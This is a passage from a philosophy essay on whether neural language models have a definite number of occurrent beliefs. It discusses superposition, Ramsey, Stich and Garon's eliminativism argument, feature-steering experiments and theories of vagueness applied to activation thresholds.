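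Even with that rule, some of what an active belief entails may be active too. Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, examined sentences that join two claims with "and". They could decode a network's representation of each claim's truth separately from that of the whole sentence, and altering the representation of one claim affected the whole. A network that accepts "Paris is in France and Proust was French" might therefore have three active judgements, one for each claim and one for the combination.

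The same can happen with "or". Tsvetkov suggests that networks use simple rules to avoid working out most consequences of their beliefs. For example, one neuron responds to subtraction problems whose answers usually lie between 150 and 180, and makes outputs in that range more likely. Tsvetkov takes this as evidence that the network does not compute pointless alternatives. But "the answer is between 150 and 180" is itself a long series of alternatives, and it follows from "the answer is 165". If the neuron's activity is part of a judgement about the range, the network could have active judgements about both the range and the exact answer.

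Tsvetkov also objects that a log of occurrent attitudes would leave out stereotypes stored in the weights, which can influence a network's output without becoming active thoughts. This is a good reason to want a fuller log, but it does not affect the number of occurrent beliefs.

### Too many readings and too many vehicles

According to Tsvetkov, superposition makes it unclear which propositions belong in the log. A single activation vector may partly align with directions for believing that Alice admires Bob, wanting to visit Peru, and believing that Carol trusts Dan. Tsvetkov concludes that the number of plausible readings is effectively unbounded. The ambiguity affects concepts, the propositions they form, and attitudes to those propositions.

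This overstates the problem for concepts. In the earlier example of a million features in random directions, tens of thousands of inactive features aligned noticeably with the activation vector, but only one sufficiently sparse combination of features could have produced it. So partial alignment with a feature's direction is not enough to make a reading plausible.

The proposition and the attitude remain ambiguous even when the active concepts are certain. If the concepts are *Alice*, *Bob* and *admires*, the network may represent that Alice admires Bob, that Bob admires Alice, or the negation of either, which gives four propositions. If the attitude could be belief, desire or supposition, there are twelve readings. The list of concepts does not determine which is correct, but other activity in the network might, as the full activation vectors did for roles in Dawlah and colleagues' experiment.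 The correct reading would then be determinate, even though someone with only the list could not know it.

That other activity may be of a different kind. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against looking for one kind of vehicle in a network. Natural languages have words that refer to things, sentences that can be true, and separate ways to mark whether a speaker is asserting or asking something. A network could likewise use different vehicles for concepts, propositions and attitudes.

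Mallory counts the distances between activation vectors among the vehicles. A language model can use these distances because its attention heads compare the vectors of different tokens. A passage of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of vectors in each layer. On Mallory's account, a relation between two vectors represents something only if the network has an operation that exploits it, so many of these pairs may represent nothing. The number of vehicles therefore depends on both which features are active and what the network does with its activations.

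## Whether beliefs that share one activation vector can act separately

In everyday explanations of behaviour, one belief can cause an action while another belief that could have caused it stays idle. Counting active beliefs seems to depend on this, because if two supposed beliefs always came, went and acted together, there would be little reason to count them as two. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that some neural networks have no states that can act separately in this way. Their networks had only a few neurons, but superposition raises the same problem on a larger scale, because each neuron in a layer may help to represent many features.

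### What common sense expects of beliefs

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that if human memory works like certain neural networks, there are no such things as beliefs. It takes no position on whether memory does work that way.

Their argument starts from three common-sense assumptions, which they call propositional modularity: beliefs have contents, they help to cause actions and other beliefs, and they are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain, lose or use them one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He needed to know about keys and refrigerators to have this belief, and acquiring it may have led him to others, such as that the keys were not in his jacket. On the common-sense view, he can still lose this belief and keep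 the others.

Functional discreteness can't strictly mean that a person can lose any belief without losing others. Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. Functional discreteness must therefore allow the loss of one belief to remove some of the beliefs that follow from it.

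A belief can also have no effect while others act. In another of Ramsey and colleagues' examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He could have relied on either belief or both, and common sense assumes that there is usually a fact about which he used.

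Some older models of memory fit these assumptions well. In the semantic networks of the psychologists Collins and Quillian, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting a node removes that proposition and leaves the rest unchanged. When the model answers a question, activation spreads along the links. If the search ends without reaching the node for "cats have paws", that memory clearly played no part in the answer.

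### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify 16 sentences, ten true and six false. They encoded each sentence as 16 binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training data.

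If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a network of this size has 68 weights and five biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. Many of these numbers contribute to every answer, and each contributes to the answers for many sentences. No part of the network represents only "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer.

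They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra sentence would add one node. The weights of Network B differed from those of Network A in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new sentence. But training a network twice on the same sentences, from different random starting weights, would usually produce widespread differences too, so the comparison is weak evidence that adding one sentence to an existing network has to disturb the others.

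### Activation patterns and occurrent beliefs

Several critics suggested that a network's beliefs are in the activations of its hidden units. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) and other sentences produce other patterns, so each belief could be a point in a four-dimensional space.

Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. Ramsey and colleagues added that people have an enormous number of beliefs at once, while a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

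The point about duration applies only to standing beliefs. Like Chalmers, Egan suggests that occurrent beliefs depend on current activations, and sees no reason to demand a single account of both kinds. Theories on which the mind stores sentence-like symbols don't give a single account either, because the mind wouldn't store enough symbols for everything a person believes.

A layer has only one activation vector at a time, but that vector can be the sum of many components, as in the earlier example with 100 active features. If each occurrent belief had to be a whole vector, a layer could have only one active belief, and Clouseau could not use his beliefs about the hotel and the train together. He could use both if each were a component of the vector and the components could act separately.

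Network A has a different shortcoming as a model of occurrent belief. It also produces a hidden pattern for "Fish have legs", which it then classifies as false. The hidden pattern is therefore more like considering a proposition than believing it, and the network classifies the proposition as true or false only at the output.

Another suggestion was that a standing belief is a disposition to produce a certain activation pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so we cannot say that Clouseau's disposition about the train contributed to his conclusion while the one about the hotel did not. This is a serious problem for Network A, which has only one hidden layer. But in a network with many layers, the belief about the train could become active in one layer and affect the next while the belief about the hotel stayed inactive.

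Ramsey and colleagues conceded that networks like theirs might contain a discrete code that no one had noticed. For example, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory but can still delete that sentence alone. They accepted that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument but wanted evidence that one was likely to exist.

### Discreteness without separate parts

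Egan objects that even if no separate part of a network represents a proposition, it does not follow that the representation has no causal role. A distributed representation could still have effects, and psychology could treat such representations as discrete causes even if the laws governing networks never mentioned them.

Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a unit with its own effect, even though its chemical structures may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The general point does not depend on this example, which is not ideal because the mutation changes a single letter of DNA and chemists can describe it precisely. Egan's reply shows that beliefs could be discrete without having separate parts, but it does not explain what would make it true that Clouseau used one belief and not the other.

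Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, took Ramsey and colleagues to be assuming that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offered a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which a single distributed representation can be added or deleted. The counterexample works only if the same representations are both distributed and separable.

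A unit with four inputs is enough to show that this combination is possible. Suppose that it receives one of four sentences, each with its own input pattern:

| Sentence | Input pattern |
|---|---|
| A | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| B | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| C | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| D | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

The patterns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Adding the patterns for A and B and subtracting the pattern for C stores A and B as true and C as false. The resulting weights are (0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The unit outputs the inner product of these weights with an input pattern, which is 1 for A and B, −1 for C, and 0 for D, since D was not stored.

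Adding D's pattern stores D as true and changes the weights to (1, −1, 1, 1). All four weights change, but the answers for A, B and C stay the same. Subtracting D's pattern would remove only D. When the input is A, the stored components for B, C and D contribute nothing to the answer. One can therefore add, remove and use the sentences one at a time, even though every weight helps to store all of them.

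This example was designed by hand, but training can produce something similar. In a network described by Shi and colleagues, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons that another feature used, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. These features were numbers in an artificial task, so the result shows that distributed states can have separate effects, but not that they are beliefs.

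The four-input unit has room for only four perpendicular patterns, so with more than four sentences the patterns must overlap, and changing one answer will disturb others. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reports this problem in language models. Repeated edits to a model's stored facts interfered with both the original facts and earlier edits, and the interference depended on how much the stored facts overlapped. Deleting a model's record of where Henry's keys are could therefore slightly change its other answers.

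### Clark's test and Stich's answer

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. This test does not require finding a separate part for each belief. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* gives the example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. This person would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

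Stich answers with the case of Clouseau. Suppose that only his belief about the train led him to his conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion from that. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich notes that such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

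The objection defeats the simple test, but a more careful version would avoid it. One could remove the activity for the train belief after Clouseau had recalled it, while keeping the hotel belief inactive, as it actually was. If he then failed to reach the conclusion, the train belief was a cause of it. In a network, this test requires a way to change the activity for one belief without changing the activity for another.

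Clark's more radical defence was to reject the idea that common sense must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent" (quoted in Stich 1994, *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*). In *Beyond Eliminativism*, he argues that talk of beliefs can usefully group together physically different mechanisms, even if it does not pick out discrete inner states. On this view, failing to find separate parts in a network would not count against the existence of beliefs. Stich responds that philosophers would need experiments to find out what ordinary people assume about beliefs.

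Friedman and Duede (2026) also put behaviour first in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that attempts to match feature directions to beliefs are too fragile to answer the main questions about language models. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, finding many directions that act separately would not by itself show how many beliefs a network has.

Stich himself came to doubt the original argument for a different reason. Beliefs could exist even if common sense is badly wrong about them, just as the planets existed even though astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about them.

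### Separate directions and leakage

Ramsey and colleagues looked for beliefs in individual units and weights, but if a network uses superposition, one could also look in its feature directions. A feature direction can involve every neuron in a layer and still be a distinct component of the activation vector. Such directions could be part of the hidden discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues thought possible but unproven.

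If the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, adding *a* times the direction wᵢ gives exactly the vector that the layer would have had if feature i were stronger by *a* and every other feature were unchanged. But if the directions overlap, the readout of another feature j shifts by

a⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩

Whether this leakage has any effect depends on how later layers read the vector.

Suppose that, in Clouseau's case, a layer has one direction for the judgement that the train is out of service and another for the judgement that the hotel is closed. The next layers produce the conclusion that the butler is lying if the readout along either direction is above 1. The train judgement is active at strength 4 and the hotel judgement is inactive.

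When the two directions overlap by 0.1, the readouts are 4 for the train and 0.4 for the hotel. Only the train judgement triggers the conclusion. Subtracting its component reduces both readouts to zero, so the conclusion disappears. The improved version of Clark's test should give this result.

With an overlap of 0.3, the hotel readout is 1.2. The later layers respond as if the hotel judgement were active, so Clouseau's network would now reach the conclusion by both routes, although only the train judgement is active. Changing the train judgement would also change everything else that depends on the hotel readout.

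Leakage of this size is unlikely between unrelated features in a wide layer. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a feature of strength 4 would typically shift another readout by about 0.06, and the largest shift would be about 0.3. But Clouseau's two judgements are related, since both undermine the butler's story. In trained models, the directions for related concepts often overlap more than chance would predict. Beliefs that could support the same conclusion may therefore be the hardest to separate, although these are the beliefs that common-sense explanations most need to treat as separate causes.

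A researcher who knows two feature directions can change one readout without changing the other. If the train and hotel directions have an overlap of 0.3, moving the vector along the train direction minus 0.3 times the hotel direction leaves the hotel readout unchanged and raises the train readout by 0.91 for each unit of the train direction added. But this also adds a negative amount of the hotel feature, so it changes both feature values. The method also can't protect every other readout at once. In 4,096 dimensions, a change can be perpendicular to at most 4,095 linearly independent directions, so any change must shift some of the million readouts.

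### Changing single features in language models

Researchers have used steering, which adds a feature's direction to a model's activations while the model runs, to test how separately single features act. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) distinguishes steering's effect on the target behaviour from its "cross-effects" on other behaviours.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the side effects of steering with 300 autoencoder features in each of four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added one unit of a feature's direction at the last token of a passage and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the model's output. Duan also measured whether the effect on the output pointed in a consistent direction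 across passages.

A small change to an activation vector shifts a later feature by roughly the inner product of the added direction and the direction to which that feature is most sensitive. Steering along a direction with many close neighbours should therefore have more side effects. In GPT-2 small, this crowding was the best predictor of how cleanly a feature acted. In Pythia-70M, side effects on other features depended more on how the direction affected the model's output. In Gemma-2-2B, other geometric properties mattered most.

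Duan also used these properties to choose features that should have consistent effects and few side effects, and tested them on new passages. In GPT-2 small, the chosen features did better on both measures than the features predicted to do worst. In Pythia-70M the improvement was clear only for consistency, in Llama-3.1-8B it was clear only for side effects, and in Gemma-2-2B it was partial. Overlap therefore explains some of the differences between features, but not in the same way in every model.

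Changing one feature can alter a later one through inference rather than leakage. If a model infers from "the Golden Gate Bridge" that the setting is San Francisco, strengthening the bridge feature should strengthen the San Francisco feature. Ramsey and colleagues allowed for such inferences in the case of Henry, whose belief about the refrigerator could lead him to believe that his keys were not in his jacket. Duan's counts combine the effects of inference with accidental ones, so they can't measure how far the features fall short of functional discreteness.

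*Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) tested more directly whether reducing overlap makes features easier to change separately. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features halfway through Gemma 2 2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, and allowed 20 features to be active per token. During further training on mathematical problems, they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared inner products between feature directions. They then fixed the directions and trained the rest of the model to work with them. They did this at three penalty strengths and once without a penalty.

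The main test used 12 features that stood for men's names and 30 arithmetic problems about men. Each trial switched off the feature for the original name in a problem and switched on the feature for another, which made 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. The model's accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

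When Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for Mike with one for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. This shows how separable the features were. It also shows how much the later layers adapted the result, since the model used the aquarium feature as part of a name instead of putting an aquarium in the story.

Other measurements were less consistent. An ideal swap would change the name and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Without the penalty, 76.3% of the original text reappeared in the same order. That share fell to 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and rose to 77.3% with the strongest. A comparison of the features the model used before and after the swap also improved only with the strongest penalty. The arithmetic results are limited evidence too because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the name of the person in a problem does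 not affect the answer.

The penalty could not make all the directions perpendicular. With 65,536 unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound keeps the root-mean-square inner product above about 0.02, which is almost the value for random directions. The improvement must therefore have come mainly from removing larger overlaps that the autoencoder had learned. Because the experiment also changed the model itself, it shows that training can make features more separable but does not establish that features in ordinary models already are that separable.

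### Storing features and using them

A feature can act separately only if later layers have a way to use it, and using it requires more of a network than storing it. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition. One task is to rearrange features so that each input feature activates a particular output feature. If the inputs were beliefs, each would lead to its own conclusion. In another task, each output is active when a particular pair of inputs is active.

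They ask how large a network must be if changing its weights can make it perform any task of one kind. For rearranging m features, the argument is a matter of counting. There are m! possible arrangements, and each needs a different setting of the weights. The weights must therefore contain at least log₂(m!) bits of information, which is roughly m log₂ m. A network with d neurons per layer has about d² weights between one layer and the next. If the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, m log m can grow no faster than d², so m can grow no faster than

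d²/log d

Adler and Shavit prove that a limit of the same form still holds if the network may make mistakes on some inputs.

For example, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights contains about 268 million bits, so it can specify any arrangement of at most about 12 million features. Adding matrices would raise this limit roughly in proportion. But the same layer has room for at least 6 × 10¹⁷ feature directions with overlaps of at most 0.2, and simple readouts can identify the active features if no more than two are active at once. Doubling the layer's width would square that number of directions but raise the limit on rearrangement to only about 45 million features.

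This limit is close to what networks can achieve when very few features are active. Adler and Shavit designed networks that compute m output features with a width of order √m log m when at most two inputs are active. Extending the design to k active inputs multiplies the required resources by a factor of order k2ᵏ log m. For k = 100, the factor 2ᵏ alone is about 10³⁰, so the design doesn't show what layers with that many active features can compute in practice.

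Shi and colleagues say that the limit applies to networks that must be able to learn any task in a family. A single task can need far fewer weights. For example, a layer that copies its input unchanged passes on every stored feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a network that makes every pairwise combination of m features available with a width d of only about √m, apart from logarithmic factors and the permitted error. The number of combinations it computes therefore grows roughly as d⁴. This can exceed the d²/log d limit because the list of combinations is fixed in advance.

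### If each belief needs its own causal role

Suppose a state counts as a belief only if it can affect later processing without help or interference from other beliefs. The number of directions that fit in a layer would then greatly overstate the number of beliefs it could support, since most of those directions might have no separate use. If different beliefs had unrelated effects, the network would have to learn each effect individually, and the number of beliefs could grow only about as fast as the number of weights.

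But many beliefs have related effects. Someone who believes that Alice admires Bob can infer that Bob has an admirer, and the same rule applies to any pair of people. A network that had learned the rule could use it for 100 million such propositions without learning a separate response to each. So the limit on arbitrary tasks does not limit how many beliefs can have their own causal roles.

To test causally for occurrent beliefs, a researcher would take the activations present at one moment, change the components that carry one candidate belief, hold the other active components fixed, and check whether later processing changed in a way that fitted the belief's content. Two candidates that passed this test independently would count as two beliefs, even if they used the same neurons. If every possible change to one changed the effects of the other in the same way, there would be no causal reason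 to count them separately.

Because of leakage, many cases fall between these extremes. Changing one component may have a large effect through its own readout and small effects through thousands of others. Requiring beliefs to act separately would mean setting a limit on acceptable leakage, and no such limit can be derived from common sense or the geometry.

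## The argument from graded activation to an indeterminate number of beliefs

A representation in a neural network can be strongly active, barely active or anything in between, but a count has to include it or leave it out. If nothing determines how active a representation must be to count as an occurrent belief, there may be no definite number of occurrent beliefs at a given moment. No one appears to have published the argument for this conclusion as a whole, but its parts are familiar:

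1. An occurrent belief is a tokening of a representation.
2. A network tokens a representation at a given moment if and only if the representation is active enough at that moment.
3. Activation is continuous, and many representations are faintly or moderately active at once.
4. No cut-off for "active enough" is privileged. Several are equally good, and they disagree about some of the representations in premise 3.
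5. Therefore, no number of occurrent beliefs is definitely correct.

Premise 1 comes from representationalism, the view of Jerry Fodor and others that believing something normally involves having an internal representation with that content. Premise 2 reflects researchers' practice of counting a feature as active when its value is above some threshold. This premise is too simple, because a rain feature can be strongly active without being part of any belief about rain. It is more plausible for representations that express a complete proposition and that the network treats as true. Premise 3 fits the measurements of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose features took values from just above the autoencoder's cut-off to many times higher.

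Premise 4 resembles a point about image classifiers in Égré's *Vagueness* (2026). A classifier may give a plant a 60% probability of belonging to a species, but someone still has to decide how high the probability must be before the label applies, and that depends partly on how bad the possible mistakes would be. Similarly, someone monitoring a network for dangerous judgements might choose a lower activation cut-off than someone who wants a summary of its main judgements.

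The argument is related to the paradox of the heap. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet repeating the step leads to a "heap" of one grain. The corresponding principle for activations, that lowering an activation by 0.001 never makes an active representation inactive, must be false, because nine thousand such steps lower an activation from 9 to 0. Premise 4 is weaker than this principle. It allows that some small step makes a difference, and denies only that one particular step is the right place for the cut-off.

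The conclusion also depends on which representations are active at the time. If every representation had a strength of either 9 or 0, any cut-off between those values would give the same count, however vague "active enough" is.

### Measurement error, vagueness and collisions

Interference can make a count look indeterminate when it is not. In the earlier example with a million features, a low threshold counted thousands of inactive features as active, but a better decoder could remove them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) draws a similar distinction in speech between which word a speaker tokened and how anyone can tell. It therefore allows that someone could pronounce a word extremely badly and still have tokened that word. Likewise, a readout that consists entirely of interference is a measurement error and gives no reason to think that the true count is indefinite.

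Correcting such errors can also hide active features. Shi and colleagues note that the nonlinear decoders in small trained networks suppress interference but also shrink genuine values. For example, a decoder might subtract 0.3 from every readout and replace negative results with zero. This removes interference of 0.2, but it also reduces a true value of 1 to 0.7 and a true value of 0.25 to zero.

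Vagueness remains even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose a researcher knows that a representation has a strength of exactly 2, while clear cases of active representations have strengths around 9. More information about the vector will not settle whether a strength of 2 counts as active. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers accept that borderline cases make a term vague, and a strength of 2 would be a borderline case.

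In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He illustrates it with an invented word, "nice", and two rules: numbers above 15 are nice, and numbers below 13 are not. The rules don't cover 14. Studying the number 14 could not fill this gap, but a further rule could, extending the word's meaning without changing what it already meant. In the same way, researchers could stipulate that a strength of 2 counts as active.

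In the pentagon, feature 2 at strength 0.62 produces the same activation vector as features 1 and 3 together, each at strength 1. Measuring the vector more accurately does not remove this collision, because the two vectors are identical. Nor does stipulating a cut-off of 0.5, which gives a count of one for the first combination and two for the second.

Whether the count is indeterminate in a collision depends on what makes a feature active. If a feature's value is a fact about the input, one of the combinations is correct, but the layer has lost the information about which one. The input or the activations of earlier layers might still show which. If only the current vector determines whether a feature is active, nothing makes one combination correct rather than the other, and the count would be indeterminate without being vague. Any later process that reads only this vector must respond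 to both combinations in the same way.

Collisions are avoidable when few features are active and their directions are well arranged, and better decoding reduces measurement error. The argument is therefore strongest when it relies on intermediate values that are really present.

### Forty clear cases and twelve borderline ones

Suppose that a network has 10,000 candidate representations, each of which would be an occurrent belief if it were active enough. At a certain moment, 40 are clearly active, 12 are borderline and the other 9,948 are clearly inactive. The measurements are exact and there are no collisions. The main theories of vagueness then disagree about how many occurrent beliefs there are:

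| Theory | "There are exactly 45" | "There are between 40 and 52" | "There is some exact number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True or false, but no one can know which | True | True |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True | True |
| Degree theory (fuzzy logic) | Partly true | Completely or partly true, depending on how one spells it out | Partly true |

Epistemicism holds that a statement about a borderline case is true or false, but that we cannot know which (Williamson 1997, *Précis of "Vagueness"*). *Can vagueness cut out at any order* explains that this view implies that a language has exactly one correct sharp interpretation. If the correct cut-off lies between the fifth and sixth strongest of the 12 borderline representations, there are exactly 45 occurrent beliefs. Premise 4 would then be false, because one cut-off is correct even though no one can identify it.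 An epistemicist could accept the conclusion only by taking "definitely correct" to mean something like "knowably correct".

Williamson argues that we cannot know the cut-off because a slight change in how people use a word could move it without anyone noticing. A correct belief about its location would therefore be too lucky to count as knowledge. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, reply with cases in which a belief is lucky in this sort of way but still counts as knowledge. They are objecting to Williamson's explanation of our ignorance, so a hidden cut-off could exist even if they are right.

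A more basic difficulty is explaining what would put the cut-off in one place rather than another. People have used "bald" for centuries, but almost no one has applied "occurrent belief" to activation vectors, and it is hard to see how existing usage could support a cut-off of 1.9 over 2.1. An epistemicist could say that a term fails to apply when usage supports neither answer. If usage supported neither answer for all 12 borderline representations, there would be exactly 40 beliefs. But there would then have to be a sharp boundary between usage that supports neither answer and usage that slightly supports one.

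Supervaluationism also uses sharp interpretations of vague language, but denies that only one is correct. Fine calls a way of making a vague term more precise a "precisification". On this view, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable precisification that makes the language completely precise, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither.

If each of the 12 borderline representations could count or not count independently, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, precisifications, and 792 of them would give a total of 45. But some of these are unreasonable because they include a weaker representation and exclude a stronger one. Fine calls logical relations among borderline cases "penumbral connections". If a representation can count only when every stronger one does, and no two have the same strength, 13 precisifications remain, one for each total from 40 to 52.

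"There are exactly 45" is true on one of these and false on the other 12, so it is neither true nor false. "There are between 40 and 52" is true on all of them, and so is "There is some exact number", even though the number changes from one to the next. The order of the words therefore matters:

- Definitely, there is some number *n* such that there are exactly *n* occurrent beliefs.
- There is some number *n* such that, definitely, there are exactly *n* occurrent beliefs.

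A supervaluationist holds that the first statement is true and the second is false. The argument's conclusion is only that the second is false, so it does not imply that the beliefs have no number.

This combination can seem suspicious because a general claim appears to be true without any instance that makes it true. *Many, but almost one* (Lewis 1999) compares it to owing someone a horse when there is no particular horse that one owes. Fine discusses the parallel case of baldness. Every complete precisification of "bald" sets a largest number of hairs that a bald man can have, but that number varies between precisifications, so the existence of a largest number does not make "bald" precise.

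Degree theories let statements be more or less true. Suppose the 12 borderline representations count as active to degrees 12/13, 11/13 and so on down to 1/13. In the usual version of fuzzy logic, "p and q" is as true as the less true of p and q, "p or q" is as true as the truer of them, and the degree of truth of "not p" is 1 minus that of p.

"There are at least 45" is then true to degree 8/13, the same degree as the statement that the fifth strongest borderline representation is active. "There are at least 46" is true to degree 7/13, so its negation is true to degree 6/13. "There are exactly 45" combines the first statement with this negation and takes the lower of their two degrees, 6/13, or about 0.46. The exact count with the highest degree of truth is 46, at 7/13, or about 0.54.

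"There is some exact number" means "there are exactly 0, or exactly 1, or exactly 2", and so on, so it is also true only to degree 0.54. "There are between 40 and 52" is completely true if it means "at least 40 and at most 52", but true only to degree 0.54 if it means "exactly 40, or exactly 41", and so on up to 52. The contradictory statement "There are exactly 45 and there are exactly 46" is true to degree 0.46.

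Fine raised this kind of objection with the example of a blob that is on the border between pink and red and is also borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be a clear case of both colours. Every part of both statements is indefinite, so a rule that uses only the parts' degrees of truth cannot distinguish the two statements. The 13 possible totals exclude one another just as pink and red do.

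One could instead treat the degrees as probabilities. Égré describes a model, based on a proposal by Émile Borel, in which the threshold for a vague word varies at random. If the threshold for "tall" has a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 180 cm is tall with probability 0.5 and a man of 185 cm with probability 0.84. With a random cut-off for activation, "There are exactly 45" has a probability of 8/13 − 7/13 = 1/13, and each other total from 40 to 52 has the same probability. "There is some exact number" has a probability of 1, and the contradictory statement has a probability of 0.

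This method agrees with supervaluationism about what is certain and also gives each total a weight. The weights are only as reliable as the distribution of cut-offs used to calculate them. For "tall", researchers can estimate that distribution by asking many speakers where they would draw the line, but there are no comparable ordinary judgements about activation vectors.

A degree theorist could also add up the degrees, which gives exactly 46 for the 40 clear cases and the 12 partial ones. This sum is more a measure of total activity than a count of beliefs, because 92 representations each active to degree 1/2 would have the same sum.

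The limits of 40 and 52 may be vague too. Fine observes that if Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, someone with slightly fewer hairs may be a borderline case of a borderline case. Similarly, it might be unclear whether the network's 40th strongest representation is clearly active or only borderline. The example avoids this by stipulating which representations are clearly active and which are borderline, but in a real network even "There are between 40 and 52" might not be definitely true. A wider range, such as 20 to 100, would be safer.

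### Whether later layers supply a cut-off

Premise 4 would be false if the network itself distinguished active representations from inactive ones. *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?* (Schröder 1999) offers some support for looking for that distinction in the network. Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie had proposed that consciousness consists in explicit representation, which they identified with stable patterns of activation in the brain's networks. Schröder replied that whether a representation is explicit depends on how the system processes it as well as on its structure. By the same reasoning, a representation could count as active if later layers respond to it. Researchers have found stable regions in language models, where small changes in activation hardly affect the output, which suggests that later layers might ignore faint activations.

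A simple network could have a completely sharp cut-off. Suppose every later neuron that takes a representation as input outputs 1 when the representation's strength is above 1, and 0 otherwise. A strength of 1.01 would then have the full effect and a strength of 0.99 would have none. This would be a good reason to put the cut-off at 1, whatever researchers' purposes were.

Real networks respond more gradually. A neuron with a ReLU might compute max(0, x − 1) from a representation's strength x. Its output is zero for strengths up to 1, and only 0.01 at a strength of 1.01. This neuron has a sharp boundary between no effect and some effect, but not between a negligible effect and a substantial one. Many language models use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, so their neurons lack even this boundary.

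The measurements of error correction in language models support the same conclusion, since even the directions most likely to be features behaved very little like switches with their own thresholds.

A representation's effect can also depend on what else is active. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the strengths of two representations. If a is 0.6 and b is 0, the first representation has no effect on the output. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the output is 0.1, and removing the first representation would reduce it to zero. So no single cut-off for a determines whether the first representation has an effect.

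Different parts of a network may also have different thresholds for responding to a representation. Suppose that the 12 borderline representations in the example have strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 3. A part that responds only above 1 responds to eight of them, which makes 48 in total, while a part that responds only above 2 responds to four, which makes 44. Each threshold gives a definite number, but nothing so far makes either number the count for the whole network. One could count the representations that affect at least one part, or only those that affect every part, but this choice also needs a justification.

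One could set the cut-off at zero, on the grounds that a representation with any effect at all is doing something. This would make the count definite in principle, but it would include thousands of representations whose combined effect might be too small to notice. It also fits poorly with the ordinary idea of occurrent belief, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a few of the many things people believe can be at the fore of the mind at once.

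The final output does not supply a clear cut-off either. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities usually change gradually. Asking whether removing a representation would change the most probable token would make the test sharp, but the same small activation would pass when two tokens had nearly equal probabilities and fail when one was far ahead. A strong judgement would also fail the test if another judgement supported the same answer, as in the Inspector Clouseau case.

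Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends partly on the network. It would be false for the simple network with a shared threshold, but the evidence from current language models gives little reason to think they have such a threshold.

### One belief with many overlapping candidates

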